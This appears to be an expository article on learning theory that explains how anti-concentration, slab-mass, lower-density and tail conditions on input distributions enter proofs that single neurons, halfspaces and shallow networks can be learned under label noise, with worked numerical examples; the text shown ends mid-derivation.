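# Anti-concentration and tail conditions on data distributions in proofs that neurons and shallow networks can be learned

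## Learning a neuron from random examples

In machine learning, a neuron is a function that takes a list of d numbers x, computes the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and applies a fixed function σ of one variable to the result. Neural networks consist of many such functions, added together and stacked. Learning a neuron means finding its weights w, or weights that predict about as well, from examples of inputs x with labels y. This tends to go well in practice, and Yehudai and Shamir (2020) remark in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* that a little experimentation suggests standard methods succeed far more widely than theorems guarantee. The theorems usually make assumptions about the distribution of the inputs, for example that they do not crowd around any one hyperplane, that some lie near the origin in every direction, or that few lie very far out.

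The setting for these theorems goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". In this setting, as described in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), a learner receives labeled inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule whose error on fresh inputs from the same distribution is at most ε. The δ allows for unlucky samples, which can mislead any method. The setting is therefore called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

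### Halfspaces, neurons and small networks

The simplest rule considered here is the halfspace, sign(w·x), which outputs +1 when w·x ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Its boundary, where w·x = 0, is a hyperplane through the origin. Only the direction of w affects the output, so we can assume w has length 1.

A single neuron σ(w·x) outputs a real number instead of a sign. The activation σ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). The leaky ReLU is max(κz, z) for some κ between 0 and 1, so it has slope κ where the ReLU is flat, a difference that is important in proofs. For both activations, the length of w now matters, because doubling w doubles the output.

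A one-hidden-layer network adds up m neurons that all read the same input:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x).

Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, fix the outer weights a_j at random values and train only the w_j, a common simplification in theory. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, pictures the ReLU case geometrically. Each neuron is affine (a linear function plus a constant) on either side of its own hyperplane, so the sum is a surface of flat pieces with creases along those hyperplanes, and learning the network means finding the creases and the slopes between them.

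### Losses and gradient descent

A distribution over pairs (x, y) consists of the distribution of the inputs x, called the marginal, and a possibly random rule that assigns a label y to each input. In their usual form, conditions such as anti-concentration concern only the marginal, so whether they hold does not depend on the labels.

For a halfspace, the natural measure of failure is the classification error, the probability that the prediction differs from y. For a neuron it is the square loss,

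F(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − y)²],

where E averages over the whole distribution. (Some authors drop the ½.) The learner cannot compute this average and works with the same quantity over its sample, the empirical risk.

Gradient descent starts from some w₀ and repeatedly steps downhill: w_{t+1} = w_t − s∇F(w_t), with s a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with one example, or a small batch, at a time. The gradient is

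∇F(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y) · σ′(w·x) · x].

Each example moves w along x by an amount proportional to the prediction error times the slope of σ at w·x. With a ReLU, that slope is zero when w·x < 0, so those examples contribute nothing to the step, however wrong their predictions are. A leaky ReLU's slope never falls below κ, so every badly predicted example has some effect.

The square loss of a neuron is not convex in w, so gradient descent need not reach its lowest point. *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s that found large numbers of spurious local minima even for one neuron. Classification error is even harder to minimise this way, because the sign function is flat except for a jump and so has no useful gradient. Gradient methods for halfspaces therefore minimise a surrogate loss. For example, *Learning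 Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve.

### Where the labels come from

In the realizable case, some function in the class produces every label exactly, so y = sign(w*·x) or y = σ(w*·x) for an unknown w*. Halfspaces are easy to learn in this case because finding one that fits the sample is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve for any input distribution. A mild relaxation for real-valued labels adds random error ξ with mean zero, so y = σ(w*·x) + ξ.

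For labels of ±1, the mildest corruption is random classification noise: each label flips independently with the same probability η < ½. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why it does so little damage. If a rule h disagrees with the true function f on a fraction R of inputs, it disagrees with the noisy labels on a fraction

η + (1 − 2η)R.

With η = 0.2, rules with true errors of 5% and 10% have noisy errors of 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same, so the rule that best fits the noisy distribution also has the lowest true error.

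Massart noise lets the flipping probability vary with the input. Each label flips independently with its own probability η(x), which the learner does not know, subject to η(x) ≤ η < ½. This fits human labelling better, as Diochnos notes, since some inputs are harder to label than others. The model is older than its name: *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) traces an equivalent one to work by Sloan and Rivest in the 1980s. The calculation above now gives a noisy error of

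E[η(x)] + E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}],

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The true f still has the lowest noisy error, but the order of the other rules can change. Suppose one rule errs on 5% of inputs, all of them free of noise, and another errs on 10%, all with η(x) = 0.4. Their noisy errors exceed that of f by 0.05 and 0.02. The rule that is twice as bad looks better. A method that improves its guess little by little, trusting the noisy error as it goes, can be led astray.

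Under adversarial label noise, the flipping probability can be anything up to 1, so an adversary may reverse every label in a region of its choosing. Only the total amount of noise is limited. This is the same as agnostic learning, in which the pairs (x, y) follow an arbitrary joint distribution. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that the labels need not correspond to a fixed function.

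### OPT and the guarantees

When no function in the class fits the labels, the benchmark is OPT, the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the distribution, because an absolute target such as "error at most ε" makes no sense. OPT is a classification error for halfspaces and a square loss for neurons, where the length of w is usually limited. If an adversary flips some of the labels given by a halfspace and that halfspace remains the best one, OPT is the fraction of labels flipped.

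Theorems then come in three strengths. The strongest guarantee error at most OPT + ε. Weaker ones guarantee C·OPT + ε for some constant C greater than 1, and the weakest give a bound proportional to √OPT, plus ε. All three bounds reduce to ε when OPT = 0. If we ignore ε, take C = 3 and use a constant of 1 in the square-root bound, an OPT of 1% gives bounds of 1%, 3% and 10%, while an OPT of 0.01% gives 0.01%, 0.03% and 1%. Reducing OPT by a factor of 100 reduces the square-root bound only tenfold, so that bound is weakest relative to OPT when the data are nearly clean.

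In *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023) aim for error C·OPT + ε, for a constant C, because they point to strong evidence that reaching OPT + ε takes d^poly(1/ε) time for a ReLU neuron, even when the inputs are Gaussian. Frei and colleagues proved a √OPT-type bound for plain gradient descent on a ReLU in 2020. In 2021 they proved another, up to logarithmic factors, for leaky ReLU networks, where OPT is the error of the best halfspace. The 2021 result is an example of improper learning, since the algorithm outputs a network rather than a member of the simpler class it competes with. Constant-factor guarantees are still standard. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), which treats data from several groups whose distributions differ, bounds the squared distance between the learned weights and the target weights by C·OPT + ε, with OPT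 adapted to the groups.

All these guarantees are for algorithms that run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of d and 1/ε. Time of order d^(1/ε) does not qualify, and is already 10²⁰ steps when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. Under Massart noise, the time should also be polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), which grows without bound as η approaches ½. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that is far too slow by this standard, because its exponent on d is itself exponential in a power of 1/(1 − 2η). The number of examples needed is rarely the main obstacle. About d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples contain enough information to identify a halfspace under Massart noise, but it is hard to extract that information in reasonable time. The confidence δ also matters little because, as Servedio explains, one can rerun the algorithm about log(1/δ) times and keep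 the rule that tests best.

Theorems also differ in which input distributions they cover. A distribution-free guarantee holds for every marginal, or in a common variant for every marginal on a bounded region. Valiant's original model is distribution-free, which is appealing because the learner needs to know nothing about the input distribution. The drawback, according to Diochnos, is that a single contrived distribution is enough to refute a claim. A distribution-specific guarantee restricts the marginal. Diochnos distinguishes two versions. In the first, the designer may know the exact distribution and tailor the algorithm to it. In the second, one algorithm has to work across a whole family of distributions without knowing which one it faces. Density and tail conditions define families of the second kind. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) is a typical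 case. It leaves the labels to an adversary but assumes that the inputs come from a broad, well-behaved family.

### Lines, planes and scale

A neuron depends on x only through the number w·x, so its analysis can use low-dimensional projections of x instead of the full density, which is hard to describe usefully in high dimensions. For a unit vector v, the distribution of v·x is the one-dimensional projection of the marginal onto the line along v. Comparing a candidate w with a target w* requires only w·x and w*·x, which depend on the projection of x onto the plane that w and w* span. The loss between the two neurons is therefore a two-dimensional integral, whatever the dimension of x. Since the algorithm may visit any w and the target is unknown, the condition in a theorem normally has to hold in every direction, or in every plane.

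The width of a slab is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. If all inputs are multiplied by ten, the slab of half-width γ, the set where |v·x| ≤ γ, contains only the inputs that the slab of half-width γ/10 contained before. Many papers fix the scale by assuming that the marginal is isotropic, meaning that it has mean zero and identity covariance, so v·x has variance 1 for every unit vector v. If the mean is already zero and the inputs do not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, a linear change of coordinates makes the marginal isotropic, and a neuron in the old coordinates is still a neuron in the new ones. Shifting the mean to zero is less harmless, because it moves the neuron's threshold away from the origin.

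Isotropy constrains the shape of a distribution very little. For example, in d dimensions, the uniform distribution over the 2d points at distance √d from the origin along the coordinate axes is isotropic. But if v points along an axis, v·x is zero with probability 1 − 1/d, so when d is large, nearly all the data lie on the hyperplane v·x = 0.

### Two neurons in one plane

Suppose two ReLU neurons have unit weight vectors w and w* 30 degrees apart. Their thresholds are two lines that divide the plane spanned by w and w* into four wedges.

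In one wedge, 150 degrees wide, both w·x and w*·x are positive. The outputs there differ by (w − w*)·x, which is zero along the line midway between the two vectors and grows away from it. In the opposite wedge, also 150 degrees wide, both sums are negative and both neurons output zero, so inputs there cannot distinguish them. In the two remaining wedges, each 30 degrees wide, exactly one neuron is active, and the outputs differ by that neuron's output. An input in the wedge where only the candidate w is active contributes to the gradient for w, while an input where only the target w* is active adds to the loss but not to the gradient.

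The halfspaces sign(w·x) and sign(w*·x) disagree only on the two narrow wedges. If the projection of the data onto the plane is rotationally symmetric, as it is for a standard Gaussian, the error is proportional to the angle between the weight vectors, and an angle of 30 degrees gives disagreement on 30/180, or one sixth, of the inputs. Under another marginal, halfspaces at the same angle could disagree on none of the inputs or on almost all of them.

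How well data separate the two neurons thus depends on where the inputs lie, and a proof has to settle three things about that:

- How much probability can a thin slab around a threshold hold? Inputs there change sides when w turns only slightly, so a crowded slab lets a tiny change in the weights alter a large share of the predictions. Anti-concentration conditions limit this mass.
- Does every wedge, in every plane, hold some data? If the inputs that could tell w from w* are missing, the loss may be small, or flat, while w is still far from the target. Lower bounds on the density address this.
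- How much of the distribution lies far out? The squared difference between two ReLU outputs grows with the square of the distance from the origin, so an input a hundred times farther out in the same direction counts ten thousand times as much, and a few such inputs can outweigh all the rest. Tail bounds limit how often they occur.

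## Bounded mass in thin slabs

Anti-concentration means that no small region holds much of the probability. For a single random number Y, the standard measure is the concentration function

L(Y, h) = sup_y P(y ≤ Y ≤ y + h),

the largest probability that an interval of length h can hold, wherever it starts. Cattaneo, Masini and Underwood (2026), in *Sharp anti-concentration inequalities for extremum statistics via copulas*, credit Paul Lévy with beginning its systematic study in 1954. Early work mostly concerned what happens as h shrinks to zero. If Y is uniform on [0, 1], L(Y, h) = h, which vanishes with h. If Y is a coin toss worth −1 or 1, L(Y, h) = ½ for every h below 2, because even the shortest interval can contain one of the two values.

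When Y has a density, the probability of an interval is the integral of the density over it, so L(Y, h) is at most h times the density's largest value. Learning proofs mostly use this bound, applied to the projections v·x.

### A density bound in every direction

Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, call a marginal U-anti-concentrated if, for every unit vector v, the density p_v of v·x satisfies p_v(z) ≤ U at every z. The bound on slabs follows in one line:

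P(|v·x| ≤ γ) = ∫ p_v(z) dz from −γ to γ ≤ 2Uγ.

For a standard Gaussian, v·x is a standard normal variable for every unit vector v, and its density peaks at 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.3989. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0798 and the slab's true mass is 0.0797. With γ = 1, the bound is 0.798 and the true mass is 0.683. Beyond γ ≈ 1.25, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Since U limits the density everywhere, the same bound holds for slabs that are not centred on the origin, which matters for neurons with a threshold.

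Papers differ on which density U bounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the density of every two-dimensional projection instead of every one-dimensional projection, and neither bound implies the other. For example, the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius √3 in three dimensions has a projection onto any line that is uniform on [−√3, √3], with density 0.289, but the density of its projection onto a plane grows without limit towards the rim of the disc. Conversely, a planar density of at most U implies a one-dimensional density of at most 2rU if the data lie within distance r of the origin. Without some such limit, the one-dimensional density can be unbounded, because the data can fill a region that gets ever thinner as it extends outwards along a line.

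### Slab bounds without a density

A distribution that gives positive probability to a single point has no density, and so no U. This excludes every finite sample, among other things. Bakshi, Kothari and colleagues, in *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians*, use a definition that avoids the problem. A distribution is (ε, δ)-anti-concentrated if

P(|v·x − a| ≤ δ) ≤ ε for every unit vector v and every number a.

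Here ε is a probability and δ is a half-width, not the accuracy and confidence parameters of PAC learning. A density bound U gives this condition with ε = 2Uδ for every δ. A single pair (ε, δ) is much weaker because it bounds the mass at only one width, and a slab half as wide may hold just as much. Suppose we draw a million points from a Gaussian in 20 dimensions. A slab of half-width 0.1 will hold at most roughly 8% of them. But some hyperplane passes through any 20 of the points, so ε must be at least 20 in a million, however small δ is.

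The two definitions are closely related. *Concentration functions and entropy bounds for discrete log-concave distributions* (2020) relates the concentration function to a density by adding to Y an independent random number, uniform on (0, h). The density of the sum at y is the probability that Y lies between y − h and y, divided by h, so its largest value is L(Y, h)/h. An (ε, δ) condition is therefore equivalent to a density bound of ε/(2δ) on each projection after adding uniform noise of width 2δ. It does not restrict the detail of the distribution at scales finer than 2δ. If ε is close to 1, the condition requires only that some share of the data lie outside each slab, which is known as a small-ball condition.

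Bakshi and colleagues point out that checking the condition on a given set of points is NP-hard in the worst case, even when δ = 0 and the question is whether a share ε of the points lies on one hyperplane. Algorithms therefore have to look for certificates that exist only for some distributions.

### How large U is for log-concave inputs

Any projection of a log-concave distribution is log-concave, and a one-dimensional log-concave density never exceeds 1 divided by its standard deviation. *Integrality Gaps for Random Integer Programs via Discrepancy* (2022) combines these two facts. If a log-concave marginal is isotropic, every one-dimensional projection has standard deviation 1, so the density bound U is 1 in every direction and in any dimension. A slab of half-width γ therefore has probability at most 2γ.

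Gaxiola, Melbourne and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-concentration inequalities for log-concave variables on the real line*, show how much room there is on either side. If M is the largest value of a log-concave density, then

1/12 ≤ M² · Var ≤ 1.

The exponential distribution attains the upper limit, and the uniform distribution attains the lower one. The lower limit holds for any density, log-concave or not, so U cannot be smaller than 1/√12 ≈ 0.289 when the variance is 1.

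For slabs through the mean, U = 1 is pessimistic. A theorem of Gaxiola and colleagues implies that a log-concave density with mean 0 and variance 1 is at most 1/√(2 − t²) at distance t from the mean, for t below √2. This is 0.707 at the mean and reaches 1 only at t = 1, where the exponential distribution has its peak. A central slab of half-width 0.1 therefore holds at most 0.142, not 0.2. Four examples, all scaled to mean 0 and variance 1:

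| Distribution of v·x | Largest density | Bound 2Uγ at γ = 0.1 | Actual mass of the slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an interval | 0.289 | 0.0577 | 0.0577 |
| Gaussian | 0.399 | 0.0798 | 0.0797 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 0.707 | 0.1414 | 0.1319 |
| Exponential, shifted | 1 | 0.2000 | 0.0737 |

The exponential distribution has the worst U of the four and the second-emptiest central slab.

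### Cubes and subspaces

The uniform distribution on the corners of the cube {−1, 1}^d is isotropic and has independent, bounded coordinates, but it is not anti-concentrated. Let e₁ and e₂ be the unit vectors along the first two axes, and let v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Then v·x = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is zero whenever x₁ = x₂, so the hyperplane v·x = 0 contains half the probability mass for every d ≥ 2. Every slab around this hyperplane, however thin, therefore has mass at least ½, so no finite U exists.

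The mass of a slab depends on its direction. Along e₁, v·x is always −1 or 1, so the slab |v·x| < 1 is empty. Along the all-ones direction, v·x is the sum of the coordinates divided by √d. For d = 100, the sum is zero with probability 0.0796, and because it is always even, a slab of half-width 0.1 contains no other value. A Gaussian gives this slab almost exactly the same mass. Yehudayoff (2018), in *Anti-concentration in most directions*, recalls the classical result of Littlewood, Offord and Erdős that along any direction with entries ±1, no single value has probability above order 1/√d. The direction e₁ − e₂ uses only two coordinates, which provide too little randomness to spread the mass out.

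The uniform distribution on the solid cube [−√3, √3]^d avoids this problem. It is isotropic and log-concave, so U = 1, and a slab of half-width 0.1 in the direction (e₁ − e₂)/√2 has probability 0.080.

Restricting the distribution to a subset of the corners, even a very large one, can put all of its mass on a single hyperplane. For example, about 8% of the corners of {−1, 1}^100 have equally many +1s and −1s, and all of these lie on the hyperplane orthogonal to the all-ones direction. Yehudayoff shows that few directions fail in this way. For any subset of 2^(βd) corners, with β fixed, the projection onto all but an exponentially small fraction of the ±1 directions takes each value with probability at most order √(log d / d). This bound does not help a learner whose target lies in one of the exceptional directions.

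More generally, if the data lie in a proper subspace, any v orthogonal to the subspace gives v·x = 0 for every input, so the slab contains all the data. This happens, for example, in an image data set where one pixel is always black. For a neuron this failure is often harmless, because the part of w orthogonal to the subspace never affects the output. One can drop that part and work inside the subspace, where the data may well be anti-concentrated. This does not work for the cube, because its corners span the whole space.

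In at least one problem, list-decodable regression, these failures limit every algorithm, not only the existing proofs. A share 1/q of the examples follow y = w*·x exactly, the rest can be anything, and the algorithm has to output a short list of candidates, one of them close to w*. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2019) proves that this is possible, given unlimited time, whenever P(v·x = 0) is below 1/q for every nonzero v. If the probability may equal 1/q, some distributions require a list of at least d candidates.

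The cube {0, 1}^d shows how this happens for q = 2. If the inputs are uniform and the labels are fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, independent of x, then each coordinate x_i equals the label on half of the inputs, and those inputs are still uniform on the cube. So d different linear functions each fit half the data exactly, and the data don't distinguish between them. The inputs where x₁ and x₂ agree are those on the hyperplane (e₁ − e₂)·x = 0, which again holds too much of the mass.

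### Where proofs use the bound

The commonest use is to show that a small turn of a halfspace changes few of its outputs. Let w and w′ be unit vectors. If w·x and w′·x have different signs, zero lies between them, so |w·x| is at most |(w − w′)·x|. If no input is longer than B, every disagreement therefore lies in the slab |w·x| ≤ B‖w − w′‖, and

P(sign(w·x) ≠ sign(w′·x)) ≤ 2UB‖w − w′‖.

Without the density bound, the left side need not be small. When the inputs are corners of the cube, an arbitrarily small rotation away from (e₁ − e₂)/√2 can change the output on a quarter or more of them.

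For unbounded inputs, let θ be the angle between w and w′ and write w′ = cos θ · w + sin θ · u, with u a unit vector orthogonal to w. A disagreement now requires |w·x| ≤ tan θ · |u·x|. Inputs with |u·x| ≤ r fall in a slab of half-width r tan θ, and the others need a separate limit, which gives

P(disagreement) ≤ 2Ur tan θ + P(|u·x| > r).

For a Gaussian, an angle of 1 degree and r = 3, the two terms are 0.042 and 0.003. The true probability of disagreement is 1/180, or about 0.0056. The bound is eight times too large because it treats every input as though |u·x| were 3. It is still good enough for many proofs, which only need the probability of disagreement to go to zero as θ does. The second term shows that a slab bound is seldom enough by itself. Unless the inputs are bounded, a proof also needs a condition that limits their tails.

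A second use is to replace the jump in a halfspace by something smoother. The ramp that equals z/γ between −γ and γ, and −1 or 1 outside, differs from sign(z) only inside the slab. The difference there is 1 − |z|/γ, so its average over the data is at most

∫ U(1 − |z|/γ) dz from −γ to γ = Uγ.

For a Gaussian with γ = 0.1, this is 0.04. The ramp has slope 10 inside the slab and zero outside, so a gradient method can use it, but only inputs in the slab contribute to the gradient. Making γ smaller brings the ramp closer to the halfspace but leaves fewer inputs to learn from.

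A polynomial can replace the ramp. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022) contains a lemma that shows this without assuming a density. If v·x lies in each interval of width h with probability at most m, and enough moments of v·x are bounded, then a polynomial of degree of order 1/h² approximates the halfspace with an average error of order m + h. The lemma needs an (ε, δ) bound at only one width, but the bound must cover every interval of that width because the halfspace may have any threshold.

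Halfspaces are also stable under small changes to the inputs rather than the weights. *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) bounds how often small Gaussian noise in x changes a function of k halfspaces. Noise with standard deviation s in every direction shifts w·x by s·g, where g is a standard normal variable. The sign can change only if |w·x| ≤ s|g|, which has probability at most 2Us|g| for a given g. Averaging over g gives a bound of about 1.6Us for one halfspace and 1.6kUs for k halfspaces. No tail bound on x is needed here, because the noise is independent of x and its tails are known.

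### One direction only: soft and hard margins

In these arguments, each slab is defined by a particular w, so a proof that involves only a few known directions needs the bound only in those directions. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) makes this point about an earlier theorem on functions of several halfspaces. The theorem assumed that every projection was anti-concentrated and had light tails, but its proof used only the projections along the halfspaces' weight vectors.

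Frei and colleagues give the one-direction version a name. A unit vector v has soft margin function φ if

P(|v·x| ≤ γ) ≤ φ(γ) for every γ between 0 and 1.

Under U-anti-concentration, φ(γ) = 2Uγ works for every v, and for isotropic log-concave inputs, φ(γ) = 2γ works. But φ can differ between directions, and it need not be linear. If p_v grows like 1/√|z| near zero, the density is unbounded, but the slab's mass shrinks in proportion to √γ.

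A hard margin is the extreme case in which |v·x| ≥ γ* for every input, so the slab is empty and φ(γ) = 0 for all γ below γ*. In two or more dimensions, no distribution has a hard margin in every direction, because each input x is orthogonal to some v. A hard margin is therefore assumed only in particular directions, usually the target's. It also doesn't limit the mass just outside the slab. For example, data on the corners of the cube has a hard margin of 1 in the direction e₁, and every point lies exactly on the edge of the slab.

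Papers do not always distinguish "margin" from "anti-concentration". *Forster Decomposition and Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) uses "large" margin to mean that the target halfspace has some non-trivial anti-concentration, and transforms the data to obtain it. A reader therefore has to check the inequality to know which condition is meant.

The soft margin enters the 2020 proof through a comparison with the best halfspace v, scaled up to length V. The algorithm minimises a convex loss such as log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y w·x is positive for a correct prediction. The expected loss of the scaled halfspace has three parts:

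- The halfspace gets a share OPT of the examples wrong. If inputs have length at most B, each of these costs at most 1 + VB.
- Some examples are correct but lie in the slab |v·x| ≤ γ. Each costs less than 1, so together they cost at most φ(γ).
- The rest are correct and outside the slab. Each costs at most log(1 + e^(−Vγ)), which is tiny once V is several times 1/γ.

This choice of V gives an error bound of order OPT/γ + φ(γ), up to logarithmic factors. A narrower slab holds less mass but increases the OPT/γ term. With φ(γ) = 2γ and OPT = 1%, and ignoring constants, the best choice is γ ≈ 0.07 and the sum is 0.28. With OPT = 0.01%, the smallest sum is 0.028. The minimized sum is proportional to √OPT, which gives the √OPT guarantee. If the best halfspace had a hard margin of 0.5, the slab term would vanish and the sums would be 0.02 and 0.0002. More generally, φ(γ) proportional to γ^p gives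 a bound of order OPT^(p/(1+p)), so the density that grows like 1/√|z|, for which p = ½, gives a bound of order OPT^(1/3).

This result involves only the best halfspace's soft margin, as does the 2021 theorem by Frei and colleagues on training leaky ReLU networks. They assume anti-concentration in every direction mainly because nobody knows beforehand which halfspace is best.

### Tsybakov's noise condition

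A condition on label noise looks so much like a soft margin that the two are easy to confuse. In the form used by Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Tsybakov's noise condition is

P(|2q(x) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^s for all t between 0 and some τ,

where q(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1. This too is a bound on the mass of a region in which some quantity is close to zero. The quantity, however, measures how uncertain the label is. It is 0 for a fair coin toss and 1 for a certain label, and the distance of x from a hyperplane plays no part. A larger exponent s means fewer ambiguous inputs. Massart noise fits in as a special case, since |2q(x) − 1| is then never below 1 − 2η. Zhang and colleagues regard even s = ∞ as realistic for image classification, where most images clearly belong to one class.

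Either condition can hold without the other. If all the inputs lie on one hyperplane but every label is certain, Tsybakov's condition holds in its strongest form and every slab bound fails. Gaussian inputs satisfy a strong slab bound even when every label is a coin toss, which violates Tsybakov's condition.

A bound on the mass in thin slabs can imply Tsybakov's condition when labels become uncertain near a hyperplane. Suppose q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) for a unit vector w, as in logistic regression. Then |2q(x) − 1| ≤ t exactly when |w·x| ≤ log((1 + t)/(1 − t)), which is a slab of half-width roughly 2t for small t. If the density of w·x is at most U, Tsybakov's condition holds with s = 1 and a constant of about 4U. This implication depends on the assumed link between labels and distance from the hyperplane.

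### Why the scale has to be fixed

Like the width of a slab, U depends on the units. Multiplying every input by 1,000 divides U by 1,000, so a bound such as "U is at most 1" is uninformative until an assumption, usually isotropy, fixes the scale. The product of U and the standard deviation does not change with the units, so a bound on it is informative. Bakshi and colleagues measure the width of each slab in standard deviations of v·x, which has the same effect as isotropy without transforming the data.

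Under the uniform distribution on the sphere of radius 1, a slab of fixed width contains more of the data as the dimension d grows. The squared coordinates of x sum to 1, so by symmetry v·x has standard deviation 1/√d. When d = 100, this is 0.1, and a slab of half-width 0.1 contains about 68% of the data. When d = 10,000, the same slab extends ten standard deviations from its center and contains nearly all the data. Frei and colleagues calculate that φ(γ) must grow at least like γ√d here, and conclude that soft margins are unlikely to give good error bounds on the sphere.

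That conclusion is right for their theorem on bounded inputs. Stretching the sphere to radius √d makes the distribution isotropic and removes √d from the slab bound, but the inputs now have length B = √d. Because B multiplies OPT in the first part of the loss, the √d factor reappears there.

Their theorem for unbounded inputs gives a better bound. It replaces B with a tail scale K, where P(|v·x| ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t/K) in every direction. Up to logarithms, the quantity to minimise over γ is then K·OPT/γ + 2Uγ, and its minimum is of order √(K·U·OPT). (The paper prints K/U instead of K·U, apparently by mistake, since its own choice of γ gives the product.) Stretching the inputs multiplies K and divides U by the same factor, so the bound does not depend on the units. On the unit sphere, K is of order 1/√d and U is of order √d, so the dimension cancels.

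## Enough data near the origin in every plane

The lower density bound requires some of the data to lie where two neurons disagree, whereas a slab bound only limits how much of the data can lie near a hyperplane. A marginal satisfies the lower density bound with radius α and height β if every two-dimensional projection has density at least β at every point within distance α of the origin. Some papers call this property spread, and others call it anti-anti-concentration.

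The disc of radius α has area πα², so at least πα²β of the mass projects into it, and β cannot exceed 1/(πα²). A wedge with its tip at the origin and an angle of ω radians contains at least ½α²βω of the mass. A standard Gaussian in any dimension projects onto every plane as a standard Gaussian, whose density at distance r is e^(−r²/2)/(2π). The Gaussian therefore satisfies the condition for every α, with β = e^(−α²/2)/(2π). With α = 1, β is 0.097 and the condition guarantees that each 30-degree wedge holds at least 0.025 of the data, compared with an actual share of one twelfth, or 0.083.

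The inequality implies a lower bound on the fraction of data in a slab, whereas a slab bound is an upper bound. Every thin slab of half-width γ around the origin cuts through the disc, so it contains at least about 4αβγ of the data. For a Gaussian and a half-width of 0.1, the lower bound is 0.038, and the upper bound from U was 0.080.

Two examples show that neither condition implies the other:

- Let x be uniform on the planar annulus between the circles of radius 1 and 2. The density of v·x never exceeds 0.368, so the slab bound holds with U = 0.368. But there are no data within distance 1 of the origin, so the lower density bound fails for every α.
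- Draw x from a standard Gaussian with probability 0.9, and otherwise from the hyperplane x₁ = 0. Every plane keeps at least 90% of the Gaussian density, so the lower bound holds with α = 1 and β = 0.087. But the slab |x₁| ≤ γ holds at least 10% of the data however small γ is, so no finite U exists.

The mixture has no density in planes that contain the x₁ axis, but the proofs below need only that every region of area A inside the disc holds at least βA of the mass, which is still true.

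### Inputs that defeat gradient descent

Yehudai and Shamir use the lower density bound to prove that gradient methods learn a single neuron from noiseless labels. They first show that some assumption of this kind is necessary for a ReLU, even if every input has norm at most 1.

In their counterexample, the learner draws each starting weight independently, as most standard initialisations do. The inputs are uniform over d points, one on each coordinate axis. The i-th point is e_i or −e_i, with the sign chosen so that the starting neuron is active on it with probability at most ½. Each target weight has magnitude 1/√d and the same sign as the corresponding point, so the correct output is 1/√d on all d inputs.

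Each input involves only one weight. If the starting neuron is inactive on the i-th input, that input contributes nothing to the gradient. No other input affects that weight, so it never changes, and the i-th input adds

(1/d) · ½ · (1/√d)² = 1/(2d²)

to the loss forever. On average at least half of the inputs start out inactive, and the probability that fewer than a quarter do is exponentially small in d. Otherwise, the loss stays at or above (d/4)/(2d²) = 1/(8d), although the target itself has loss zero. A neuron that always outputs zero has loss 1/(2d), so training may remove at most three quarters of that. Both numbers shrink with d only because the inputs have length 1. With inputs of length √d, they would be 1/8 and 1/2.

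If the initialisation is symmetric around zero, any choice of signs causes the failure, so it does not require an adversary who knows how the learner starts. A more general lemma in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that once the set of active examples stops changing, gradient descent on a single ReLU is identical to gradient descent on a linear model trained only on those examples. Here, with small steps, the set never changes.

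Adding the opposite points does not prevent the failure. Suppose the inputs are e_i and −e_i for every i, and all target weights are positive. If a weight starts negative, the neuron is active on −e_i, where the correct output is 0. Gradient descent with small steps moves the weight towards zero but never past it, so the neuron never becomes active on e_i. These 2d points are isotropic when scaled to length √d, so isotropy alone is not enough for gradient descent to succeed. The data still contain enough information to learn the neuron, since *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron* (2023) proves error bounds on such inputs for GLMtron, which omits the factor σ′(w·x) from the gradient.

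Yehudai and Shamir attribute the failure to all the data lying in a few well-separated regions. They add that the argument still holds if we replace each point with a small smooth cloud, so it is not enough for the marginal to have a density.

The proof also needs an assumption about the activation σ. Suppose σ is periodic, like a sine wave, and the inputs are Gaussian. An earlier theorem by Shamir then implies that the gradient at any fixed w has variance exponentially small in d over random target directions, so a tiny amount of noise hides its dependence on the target. Yehudai and Shamir therefore assume that σ never decreases.

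### Why the gradient points towards the target

Let w* be the target, with length 1. After a gradient step of size s, the squared distance to it is

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2s ∇F(w_t)·(w_t − w*) + s²‖∇F(w_t)‖².

If the dot product ∇F(w)·(w − w*) is positive, a small enough step brings w closer to w*. With noiseless labels, the dot product equals

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − w*·x)].

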